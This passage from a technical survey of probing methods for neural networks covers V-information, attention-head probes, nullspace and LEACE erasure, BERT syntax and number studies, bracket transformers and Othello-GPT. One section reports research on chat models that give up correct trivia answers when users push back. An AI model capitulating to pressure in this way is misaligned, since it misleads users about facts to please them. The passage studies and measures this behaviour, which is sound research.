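I_V(h → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h)

where H_V(Z | h) is the lowest average loss, −log₂ q(Z | h), that any decoder q in V can achieve. H_V(Z) is the lowest loss that decoders of this kind can achieve without seeing the activation. If V includes the true probabilities, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller sets of decoders it is usually lower. In the two-unit example, the activation carries 1 bit about the label for the set of all linear decoders, but only 0.49 bits for decoders that read nothing except unit one.

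*Conditional probing* (2021) bases probing on V-information. Training a probe means searching a set of decoders, V, for the one with the lowest loss. The probe's architecture determines V, so the probe's score estimates V-information. The same score gave a lower bound on mutual information, but V-information can differ between layers.

V-information can rise as a network processes its input, just as decrypting a message makes it easier to use. *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the network only makes existing information more usable. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls the measure "observer-relative", which describes both its strength and its problem, since it gives "easy to extract" an exact meaning but only after someone has picked the observer.

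It also leaves out how hard it is to find the best decoder. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) accounts for this by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the extra bits needed because the probe has to be learned.

### A probe built like an attention head

In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose choosing the probe based on the network's own architecture. They sort earlier advice about probes into three principles, which they trace to Alain and Bengio, their own 2020 paper, and Hewitt and Liang, and add a fourth.

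| Principle | What the probe should be | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | A linear model, like the network's final layer | What a linear final layer could read |
| Maximum information | As complex as necessary | All the information in the activations |
| Easy extraction | As simple as possible without losing accuracy | How accessible the information is |
| Architectural bottleneck | A copy of one component's architecture | How much that component could extract |

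The fourth principle includes some of the others as special cases. The final step of a language model is a weighted sum followed by a softmax, so a copy of that step is a linear probe. If the copied component can extract all the information, the copy is the maximum-information probe.

They applied the principle to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare words with each other. The property was the sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word that governs it. In "greed can blind love", for instance, "blind" governs "greed" and "love". A head compares words i and j by multiplying their activations by two tables of weights, K and Q, and taking the dot product:

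α_ij = (K h_i) · (Q h_j)

A softmax then turns the scores for word i into weights w_ij that add up to 1. In a working transformer, these weights control how much information moves between positions. The probe uses them to give each possible tree a probability:

q(tree | h) = (product of w_ij over the tree's links) / (sum of the same product over all possible trees)

A sentence has far too many possible trees to list, but the matrix–tree theorem gives an efficient way to compute the sum over them. The probe's K and Q start random, and training adjusts them to fit trees that linguists have annotated. Each produces a list of 64 numbers per word, as in the model's own heads.

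The model was multilingual BERT, and the English sentences had 15 words on average. Using a larger parsing network, Pimentel and colleagues estimated that a sentence contains 31.2 bits of information about its tree. The attention-head probe extracted at most 28.0 of these bits (90%), at layer 7. This means reading the activations typically made the correct tree about 270 million times more probable than guessing from word positions alone. Two related models gave similar results (27.7 bits at layer 7 for ALBERT and 25.5 bits at layer 9 for RoBERTa), but an untrained copy of BERT did not.

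They also tested a more constrained probe that uses the same table for K and Q, as some earlier syntax probes had done. This makes the score between two words the same in both directions, so it is harder to tell which word governs the other. This probe recovered only 23 bits. A researcher who used it to judge what attention heads can do would have underestimated them by 5 bits, because the heads don't have this restriction.

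In a final experiment, Pimentel and colleagues put the weights that BERT's own heads compute into the same formula. None of the heads produced anything close to a dependency tree. Although BERT's heads could extract most of the tree, there is no sign that any one of them does.

This doesn't show that BERT ignores syntax. Pimentel and colleagues mention that different heads may each track some of the links. A head's attention might also depend on grammatical information without following the links of a tree. The paper leaves open whether BERT uses the information, and describes the probe's result as an upper limit on what a head actually extracts. That limit is approximate, since a trained probe may do worse than the best possible head. It also applies to one head at a time, and several heads together might extract more.

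The probe has exactly the same form as a part of BERT, which is about as much resemblance as anyone could build in beforehand, but the weights it learned from the annotated trees don't match those of any of BERT's heads. This is useful evidence against treating the probe as a stand-in for the network's own decoder.

### Where linear probes come from, and where products do better

In May 2026, Lee and Kondor used the architecture in a different way, to derive which kinds of probe are reasonable in the first place. The argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* starts from the final layer. Let h(x) be a network's final activation for input x, and let U be the table of weights that turns it into output scores. Suppose that a second network, with activations h′(x) and weights U′, gives the same scores for every input:

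U′ h′(x) = U h(x)

If U′ has full rank, it has a left inverse, written U′⁺. Multiplying both sides by it gives

h′(x) = (U′⁺ U) h(x)

So the second network's activations are a fixed linear function of the first's. If the activations also span the whole space, this function is invertible. If the output step can include offsets, the activations can also differ by a constant shift.

Because of this result, they require a family of probes to be stable under changes of coordinates. They also require it to be simple, meaning that every probe in it is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only families that meet both requirements are the sets of all polynomials up to a chosen degree. Linear probes are degree 1, and degree 2 adds products of pairs of units.

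Subject–verb agreement shows why products can matter. Let s be +1 if the subject is plural and −1 if it is singular, and define v the same way for the verb. The two agree when sv = +1. No weighted sum a·s + b·v + c can be positive for both agreeing pairs and negative for both disagreeing pairs, because adding the sums for the agreeing pairs gives 2c > 0, while adding the sums for the disagreeing pairs gives 2c < 0.

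Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes for simple properties of single words in Pythia, a family of small language models. They applied these probes to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair, and trained a further probe on the scores to detect agreement. The table shows how often this probe ranked an agreeing pair above a non-agreeing one. The "single product" version multiplies two weighted sums of the scores, and the "all products" version can use every pair of scores.

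| Model | Linear | Single product | All products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million weights | 73.3% | 90.1% | 81.9% |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 74.0% | 93.0% | 85.5% |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 75.5% | 95.5% | 87.2% |

The single product performed much better than the larger family, which contains it but overfit the training data. Probes trained directly on the raw activations did worse still, by 20 to 32 points.

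This doesn't show that Pythia computes agreement by multiplying. To stop the probe from picking up on features of particular sentences, Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb of every pair from different sentences. Pythia never processed the two words together, so it can't have computed whether they agree. The product probe computed agreement itself from the grammatical number readable at each word. It is a good way to extract agreement from a pair of activations, but there was no decoder in the network for it to resemble.

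Lee and Kondor also note that their derivation is exact only for the final layer. Earlier layers feed into attention and nonlinear functions, so they may require other families of probes.

### Does locating depend on the proxy reading?

The history of probing BERT suggests that Harding's two jobs for a probe overlap. Information alone doesn't distinguish one layer from another, so a probe that locates information needs a restricted set of decoders. Different sets can give different answers about where a property is, so the researcher has to choose one. If the goal is to understand the network, the natural choice is the set available to the downstream system. Pimentel and colleagues came close to this idea in 2020 when they wrote that simple probes may reveal whether "downstream consumers" can easily use the information. On this view, "easy to extract" means "easy for the rest of the network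 to extract", and a probe can locate a property only if it is already a fair proxy for the network's own decoder.

One reply draws on Harding's distinction between using a probe to stand in for the network's decoder and using it to locate information. When a probe is used to locate information, its restrictions only have to bring out differences between layers, because the researcher can use other probes as proxies for the intervention itself.

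Suppose that an early layer holds s and v in separate units, and a later layer holds their product in a single unit. A linear probe for agreement would perform at chance on the early layer and perfectly on the later one. Even if the downstream system read the later unit nonlinearly, perhaps by comparing it with stored examples, the probe would still have found the right layer.

But suppose that, in the same case, nothing downstream uses the later unit, and the network gets its answer from an attention head that multiplies s and v directly. The linear probe would then lead the researcher to a unit that doesn't affect the answer. A probe built like an attention head would have shown that agreement is also easy to extract from the early layer.

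The dependence argument is therefore too strong, but it is partly right. How easily a linear decoder can extract a property at layer 7 does not depend on what the downstream system does. But a researcher who expects an intervention at layer 7 to work has to assume that layers where the probe can easily extract the property also tend to be layers where the network can. This assumption is about how the layers rank, and it is much weaker than the proxy reading.

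The attention-head probe falls between these two. It belongs to the same set of decoders as BERT's heads, so its peak at layer 7 shows where a real component could best extract a tree. This is a better reason to look at layer 7 than a peak for some arbitrary kind of probe, even though BERT's actual heads do something else. If locating information depends at all on the probe resembling the downstream system, the probe only has to resemble something that system could compute.

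Harding's standard for a good locator seems too loose, because many restrictions bring out differences between layers, and not always the same ones. ELMo's first layer scores higher on accuracy and its second on selectivity, and the standard gives no reason to prefer either measure. One sensible approach is to try several kinds of probe that the downstream system could plausibly implement, and to trust their results where they agree. For syntax in BERT, they agree fairly well. Layer 7 of 12 is at the same relative depth as layer 14 of 24, which is near the middle of the range where Tenney and colleagues' weights clustered.

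Where the maps differ, researchers can intervene at each candidate layer, as Zhang and colleagues did with Chameleon. They used the model's text and image embeddings, rather than a trained classifier, to find the direction they removed. They could therefore search for the most important layer without a trained probe as a proxy, which supports Harding's view that the two jobs can be separated in practice.

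## Removing what a probe found from a language model

The direction that Zhang and colleagues deleted from Chameleon came from the model's embeddings. Deleting a direction found by a trained probe tests the proxy reading. If the probe resembles the network's own decoder, the deletion should damage the behaviour that depends on the property.

Removing what a probe found will not necessarily damage a network's performance, because networks keep information that their training never required. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Some networks trained only on pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help them. Others trained on the same number of ordinary pairs, about 70,000. Probes distinguished past from present in new sentences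 about equally well in both cases. For one type of network, their accuracy was 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing gives 50%.

Much of this information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%. But networks can also encode pure noise. In a further experiment, the task was to determine whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

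These probes had a hidden layer, so they could extract more than a linear probe. The experiments also concern what the task required, which is not quite the same as what the networks used. A network trained only on the past tense might still respond to tense when given a present-tense sentence. Researchers have to change the activations to find out whether it does.

### Iterative nullspace projection

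Projecting out a probe's direction disables that probe, but a new probe can often find the property along other directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the projection, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of activations for which all its weighted sums are zero. For a property with two labels, this removes one direction.
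3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and project out its directions too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.

Each new probe's directions are at right angles to the earlier ones, so researchers can remove them all with a single projection while the network runs.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on vectors for words strongly associated with men or women. A linear classifier distinguished the two groups with 100% accuracy before the method was applied and 49.3% after 35 rounds. A classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

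The method can also remove too much. In the two-unit example, the first projection leaves both units holding n + z/2, from which a new probe predicts the label correctly 69% of the time. The next projection sets both units to zero. This removes the label but also the noise n, which is unrelated to the label and which the network might need for something else.

### Removing a property in one step

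*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. It relies on the theorem that a linear probe can't improve on a constant guess if and only if the average activation is the same for every label. A linear probe's average output for a label equals its output at that label's average activation. With a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, variation around that average output can't lower the average loss. So if the average activations are all the same, the probe can do no better than a constant guess, which proves one direction of the theorem.

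LEACE makes the averages coincide while changing the activations as little as possible, in terms of mean squared distance. It first rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction and no correlations (whitening). It then finds the part that covaries with the labels, converts that part back to the original scale and subtracts it. For two labels, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c]

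where μ is the average activation, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and c lists each unit's covariance with the label. The fraction estimates the label from the activation, and c determines where to subtract it.

In the two-unit example, c is (1, 0) and the fraction equals unit one minus unit two, which is z. LEACE therefore subtracts z from unit one and leaves unit two unchanged, so both units now hold n. It uses the probe's direction to measure the label but removes the label along c, a different direction. All three downstream systems end up at 50%, including the one that reads unit two, which a single projection had raised to 69%.

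Simpler methods can also avoid the repetition. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one projection along the difference between the group averages reduced linear classifiers' ability to predict gender about as much as 35 rounds of INLP, and disturbed other relations between words less. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the usual way of deleting a steering direction is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean, equal variances and no correlations. The two units in the example are correlated, so they don't meet the last condition.

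The theorem covers convex losses, but not every measure of a probe's success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a recent analysis of removal methods, points out that a linear score can still rank examples by label when the two classes have equal averages. Suppose a unit is always 0 for singular nouns, while for plural nouns it is 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest. Both averages are 0, so LEACE doesn't change the unit. But a plural noun has a higher value than a singular one 90% of the time, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly.

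That paper also distinguishes removing a property overall from removing it within each group that matters for the task. For example, a unit's value might be +1 for plural nouns and singular verbs, and −1 for singular nouns and plural verbs. In a balanced set, its average value is the same for singular and plural words, yet it still shows whether a word known to be a noun is singular or plural. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed the same risk with gender, which might be undetectable across a whole dataset but still detectable among nurses.

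### Amnesic probing of BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They removed six properties, one at a time, from the final layer of the 12-layer model. The input included the word BERT had to predict, and BERT predicted it correctly 94% of the time before any removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

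| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed, of 768 | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of grammatical link | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
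| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged BERT's predictions far more than removing random directions did. Probes could also detect phrase boundaries well above the baseline, but removing that information made BERT's predictions slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had used this information in earlier layers.

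They also report that probe accuracy had no relationship with damage, with a rank correlation of only about 0.09 in size (p = 0.87). This is limited evidence, because damage always increased with the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738. Subtracting the damage caused by removing random directions raises the correlation to about 0.58, which is still not significant with six properties. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence, because it shows directly that BERT's final step can do without something a probe easily finds. Belinkov, however, mentions a later study that found a link between how easily a property can be extracted and whether a model's predictions follow it.

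When the researchers hid the word and BERT had to guess it from context, removing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT replaced words like "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final". This is close to what Harding means by output getting worse in an expected way, since a model that has lost part-of-speech information should confuse grammatical words with words of other kinds.

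The damage from removing part of speech at earlier layers didn't match the probes' accuracy at those layers. With the word visible, probes could extract part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most damage at layer 11, where the drop was about 41 points larger than with the random control. With the word hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes were accurate only towards the last layers. A researcher using probe accuracy to choose where to intervene would probably have skipped layer 3.

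### Grammatical number

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) chose a task that BERT could not do without information about grammatical number. Given "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to assign "goes" a higher probability than "go" because "boy" is singular. They used INLP to remove the number information either at the noun or at the blank where the verb belongs. The table shows how many percentage points BERT's accuracy fell.

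| Layer | Number removed at the noun | Number removed at the blank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 4 |
| 3 | 29 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing the same number of random directions caused a drop of at most 6 points at layer 0 and at most 1 point at any other layer. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) counts this kind of damage as evidence for Harding's Use criterion.

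A probe can decode the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards BERT's prediction no longer depends on that information at the noun, because it has already reached the blank. Most of it gets there indirectly, through other words. Preventing the blank from attending to the noun reduced performance by only about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the noun reduced it by up to about 40.

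BERT also represents grammatical number in different directions for nouns and verbs. The noun and verb probes point in roughly opposite directions in the first six layers and are mostly at right angles in later layers. Removing the verb directions at the noun did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions at the blank.

Lasri and colleagues also trained a probe on nouns and verbs together. It could predict number perfectly from nouns, verbs and the blank. But removing the directions that INLP found with this mixed training set had little effect at the blank, while removing the directions found from blanks caused a drop of up to 33 points there. So a linear probe can predict a property perfectly at a place where the network uses it and still lead researchers to the wrong directions. Whether a probe can stand in for the network's own decoder depends on its training examples as well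 as its type.

### Models that give in to pushback

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (November 2026), Aamir and Bin Adil applied a similar test to a more complex behaviour. They asked chat models trivia questions, objected to the answers, and recorded whether the models switched from right answers to wrong ones. Some objections only expressed doubt, while others cited an expert, expressed distress or appealed to what other people thought.

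Their probe was the average difference between a model's activations just before it gave in and just before it held firm, calculated within each question. They scored it on questions left out of the calculation, using AUROC, the probability that a random case of giving in scores higher than a random case of holding firm. Chance is 0.5, and they decided in advance that a usable direction needed at least 0.70. None of the five models with up to 3 billion weights reached this threshold, but all three larger ones did.

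They then deleted the direction at every layer in three models and asked a separate set of questions.

| Model | AUROC | Reversals before | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

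Deleting the highest-scoring direction reduced reversals by about a quarter, while deleting the others had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that how well a probe works predicts whether its direction matters, but statistical significance does not. In the smallest model, the direction scored significantly above chance, but deleting it made no detectable difference.

The researchers say they would not generalise a specific number from three models. Each score comes from a different model, so the results can't separate the effect of the score from other differences between the models. The interval for the smallest model also includes a drop of 4.8 points, so that model's direction could matter as much as the one in the model with 7 billion weights. The Llama result is a clearer null result, although that model fell into repetitive loops in 13% of conversations, with or without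 the deletion. A fourth model, with 14 billion weights, scored 0.720, but the researchers put off its ablation to stay within budget. They predict the ablation would show no effect.

### When removal changes nothing

An unchanged output may mean that the network doesn't use the information where it was removed. The noun's number after layer 8 is a convincing example, because removing it in the same way at earlier layers did a lot of damage. This suggests that BERT uses the noun's number in earlier layers but not after layer 8.

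A second copy of the information may also remain. Suppose unit one holds a label z that is either +1 or −1, and unit two holds z plus noise with a variance of 0.1. A probe fitted by least squares puts all its weight on unit one, because unit two adds no further information about z. Deleting the probe's direction leaves unit two intact, and a downstream system that uses unit two still gets the label right 99.9% of the time.

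One remedy is to set random units to zero while the probe trains. Harding also suggests using these "dropout probes", which she credits to Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), to find a wider range of proxies. If each unit in the example has a 50% chance of being zero, the best weights become about 0.71 and 0.59. With that direction deleted, a new linear probe is right only 70% of the time. INLP instead deals with copies by searching for another direction after each deletion, whereas the pushback study removed only one direction per model.

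Repeating a linear search doesn't help if the network reads the property nonlinearly. In the gender experiment, a classifier with one hidden layer was still 85% accurate after the removal. Harding first points out that INLP assumes every plausible proxy is linear. If some are nonlinear, INLP can fail even her ablate condition, which requires every plausible proxy to become less certain. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by training a small neural network as the probe and using its gradient at each activation to decide what to remove.

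Later layers can also restore what an earlier layer has lost. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the word visible, the accuracy of probes on later layers recovered to within 6 to 13 points of its usual level. This probably also explains why removing number from the blank before layer 9 had so little effect, since the blank could still collect it from other words. *LEACE* proposes removing the property from every layer in turn, which it calls concept scrubbing. In the pushback study, deleting a direction at every layer prevented the models from rewriting that direction, but not from using another one.

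A probe may give a large weight to a unit whose removal has little effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, a 2022 study of four image-recognition networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-101, removed the units that probes identified as most selective for particular classes. Performance fell only slightly, and only in some cases. A combination of a unit's selectivity and its average activity predicted the damage better. This makes sense because a probe can make up for a weak signal with a large weight, but setting a unit to zero changes little if it was usually near zero.

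Training new probes after the removal helps separate these explanations. If a nonlinear probe or a probe on a later layer still succeeds, the unchanged output is only weak evidence that the network does not use the property. If every new probe fails and the output is still unchanged, it is much more likely that the network does not use the property.

### When removal does damage

If deleting the directions a probe found harms the network's performance, the network may have been using the property, but the deletion may also have removed something else. For example, word position is correlated with grammatical role, so a probe for roles may rely partly on position. Deleting that probe's directions would then harm a network that uses position but not role.

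Harding's second point about INLP is that it does nothing to protect other properties, although her control condition requires that protection. INLP also removes more than her definition of an ablation requires. This makes a null result more informative, because a very small ablation can miss real use of the information. Harding still considers INLP useful for coarse-grained evidence.

Elazar and colleagues tested whether the removal had damaged other properties by giving BERT the correct labels back. They attached a short list of numbers for each label to the altered activations and retrained the final step. For coarse part of speech, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so losing that property could account for the damage. For grammatical links, accuracy recovered only to 74%, which suggests that removing 738 of the 768 directions had also destroyed much other information. The test somewhat overstates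 recovery, because the extra labels and retraining add 3 to 4 points even when nothing has been removed.

The study of grammatical number has a stricter control than removing random directions, which may do little harm because most of them carry little that the network needs. The verb directions carry information about number, but removing them from the noun did no harm. Deletion in general is therefore unlikely to explain the damage from removing the noun directions.

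The pushback result is less secure. Its control deletion was done in a different model, so it can't show that deleting some other direction in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model would have left reversals unchanged. Each question also had only one conversation for each type of objection, so every comparison between giving in and holding firm also compared two types of objection, and the direction may partly reflect their wording. Aamir and Bin Adil calculated a separate direction for each type of objection and found that these were positively related, though some only weakly (the cosines for this model ranged from 0.10 to 0.50). The deletion probably affected something connected with giving in, but it may also have affected how the model represents different kinds of pressure.

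In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) test how sensitive a model's prediction loss is to a probe's directions without removing anything. They calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's activations, which shows which small changes would affect the loss most. They then measure how much of the gradient lies along the probe's directions, compared with the same number of random directions, and subtract the result for a control probe trained on random labels. In Pythia-1B, after the first 32 steps of training, this difference was positive in 90% of the measurements across 12 properties and all layers, so the loss was usually more sensitive to the real probe's directions than to the control probe's.

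But the measure didn't rise and fall with decodability. For part of speech, it peaked early in training and then declined, while probe performance generally kept improving. Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes. Deleting a whole direction could have a large effect even where the gradient is small, so the method can't replace removal as a test of use.

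## Brackets and board games in small transformers

Ablations in BERT are hard to interpret partly because nobody knows which variables BERT should be using. Researchers can avoid this problem by training small transformers on artificial tasks with exact rules, where they can calculate the correct value of each variable at every position and work out which variables the task requires.

### Three variables in a string of brackets

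In a balanced string, each closing bracket matches the most recent opening bracket that is still unclosed. So "([{}])" is balanced and "([)]" is not. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained models to predict the next bracket in balanced strings and studied three variables:

- Depth is the number of brackets currently open. In "([{}])" it goes 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0.
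- Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.
- The top of the stack is the most recent bracket that is still open. After "([{}" it is "[".

The models have two layers, one attention head in each layer, and at most 64 units per activation. The main strings use 20 types of bracket and nest up to 10 deep, while harder versions use up to 40 types and a depth of 18. Whether a string opens a new bracket or closes the current one is random, so a model can reliably predict only the type of a closing bracket. For closing brackets at least 10 positions after their opening brackets, the main models predicted the type correctly at least 98.2% of the time, and the models for the harder strings at least 99.8%.

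Linear probes on the final layer's activations recovered depth fairly well. In the main model, the correlation between predicted and true depth was 0.67. In the harder versions, R² was between 0.71 and 0.89, or correlations of roughly 0.84 to 0.94. Distance was much harder to recover, with a correlation of 0.35 and an R² below zero. A probe for the top of the stack was right every time.

Sharma and colleagues then tried two interventions, removing the probes' directions from the activations and blocking attention between particular positions. At a closing bracket, the models' second layer normally gives over 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket, which would get under 2% if attention were spread evenly.

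| Intervention | Models | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the depth direction | Harder versions | 0.000 |
| Remove 8 distance directions | Main model | −0.015 |
| Remove 8 random directions | Main model | −0.485 |
| Block attention to the matching bracket | Harder versions | −0.967 |
| Block attention to a random position | Harder versions | −0.014 |

They used activation patching to find out when the matching bracket's type reaches the position where the model needs it. They changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model predicted the wrong closing bracket, then restored the original activation at the closing position, one stage at a time. Restoring it before the second layer's attention had no effect, while restoring it afterwards always corrected the prediction. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the perfect recovery is guaranteed because no later stage uses information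 from other positions. The lack of recovery at earlier stages is what shows that the bracket's type arrives through the second layer's attention.

A version with English sentences gave similar results. The model had to match a verb to its subject, with up to three distracting nouns in between, and was over 99% accurate. Blocking attention from the verb to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, the model also used the first layer, so the researchers had to block attention in both. Probes read whether the subject was singular or plural with at least 99% accuracy, but the paper reports no test of removing that information. The English version therefore confirms that the attention link matters, but it doesn't show that a decodable variable is unused.

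### Removing a direction and cutting a route

Sharma and colleagues conclude that these models depend on attention to the matching bracket much more than on the directions their probes found. They are right that decoding a variable doesn't show that the model uses it, but their experiments are weaker evidence that particular variables are unused.

This compares two very different interventions. Blocking attention stops information from reaching a position, whereas removing a direction deletes one form of that information after it has arrived. The model certainly needs the top of the stack, yet removing the direction the researchers' probe had found for it also did far less damage than blocking attention, so their reasoning about depth would imply that the top of the stack is unused too.

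They take this result to mean that the model uses the top of the stack in its attention pattern and not in its activations. But the output step reads only the final activation, so that activation must contain the bracket's type in some form when the model predicts it. The removal probably left the type in a form that the output step can read.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, checked for leftover depth information by training new probes on transformers and other sequence models that had learned to report bracket depth. In one transformer layer, a probe read depth perfectly, and so did a new probe trained after Jiang removed the first one's direction. Sharma and colleagues report no such check, so we don't know whether depth was still readable after they removed their probe's direction.

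A model could also use depth to predict that when a string is at its maximum depth, the next bracket must be a closing one. The accuracy measure would miss this use because it only tests whether the model predicts the type of closing bracket, and depth gives no information about type.

The evidence on distance is better, because removing random directions did much more damage than removing the same number of distance directions. The final output step evidently makes little use of the distance directions. That conclusion applies only to the final layer, and the paper's appendix suggests that the same directions matter earlier.

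Attention compares a query from one position with a key from another, each a weighted version of the activation at its position. Sharma and colleagues removed the components of queries and keys that corresponded to the probes' directions. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. They conclude that the decodable directions probably help the model compute its attention.

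They report no random control for this experiment, and removing 8 random directions from the final activations caused serious damage, so some of the drop may not depend on which directions were removed. If the result holds up, the same directions are nearly irrelevant to the output step but important to the attention step before it, and calling them unused without specifying the step would be misleading.

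A probe treated as a stand-in for the network's own decoder must therefore be tested separately against each downstream system. A probe on the final layer could resemble the way attention reads an earlier activation and still be a poor stand-in for the output step. For locating information, the final layer is a good place to read the top of the stack, but a researcher who looked only there would miss the attention step that brings the information in.

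### When the answer depends on depth

Jiang explains why a linear probe might decode depth even from a model that has no use for it. Depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets, so a linear probe can recover it from any activation that contains both counts. The model might have computed the counts for another purpose, or they might be a by-product of averaging over earlier positions.

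In Jiang's own bracket task, the models had to report the depth at every position, so they needed that information. They lost close to a third of their accuracy when Jiang removed a single probe direction, although a new probe could still read depth. Jiang then used INLP, which keeps removing directions until linear probes fail. Two pretrained models adapted to tasks of this kind lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy under INLP, but less than 3% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

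*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* reports an even larger effect in models trained on languages whose rules depend on counting. Removing one direction that a probe had found for stack depth reduced the models' accuracy on whole sequences to nearly zero.

Linear probes could read depth in all three studies, but removing a depth direction seriously harmed performance only in the two where the answers depended on depth. The models and methods also differed, so the task may not fully explain this result. Still, the task's requirements predicted the effect of removal better than the probe's success did.

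### Reading the board in Othello-GPT

In the bracket studies, the researchers knew how to label the variables they were looking for, but for Othello they had to discover the right labels.

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must enclose a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the enclosed discs then change colour. A list of moves shows which squares are occupied, but working out the colours of the discs requires tracking every flip.

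Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million random legal games to predict the next square played from the list of earlier ones. It was never given the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Another copy, trained with one of the four possible opening moves excluded, made an illegal top prediction only 0.02% of the time, on games it could not have memorised.

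Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced it to 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. They concluded that the network's representation of the board was "nonlinear in an essential way".

A nonlinear probe might compute the board for itself from a record of the moves, a problem that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, raises about this study. The researchers therefore tested whether they could use the probe to change the network's predictions. To change a disc from black to white, they adjusted the activation x in small steps:

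x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here L is the probe's loss when the correct answer is the altered board, and α is the size of each step. They repeated this at several layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up information about the original board. They then counted errors by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. An error was a legal move missing from the predictions or an illegal move included in them.

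Editing the activations reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network's predictions depend on information about the board that edits made with the probe can change.

### Mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda doubted that the network needed such a complicated representation. He examined individual units and noticed that some were active on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. The network seemed to be tracking which discs belonged to the player about to move.

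Relabelling the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's point of view made linear probes work. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reported accuracies of up to 99.6%, compared with about 75% for linear probes with the old labels. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found nearly the same improvement and showed that linear probes also worked on a one-layer version of Othello-GPT.

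The table compares the labels at five depths. The figures for the "black" and "white" labels come from Li and colleagues, and those for "mine" and "yours" come from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*.

| After layer | Linear, black/white, untrained network | Linear, black/white | Nonlinear, black/white | Linear, mine/yours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
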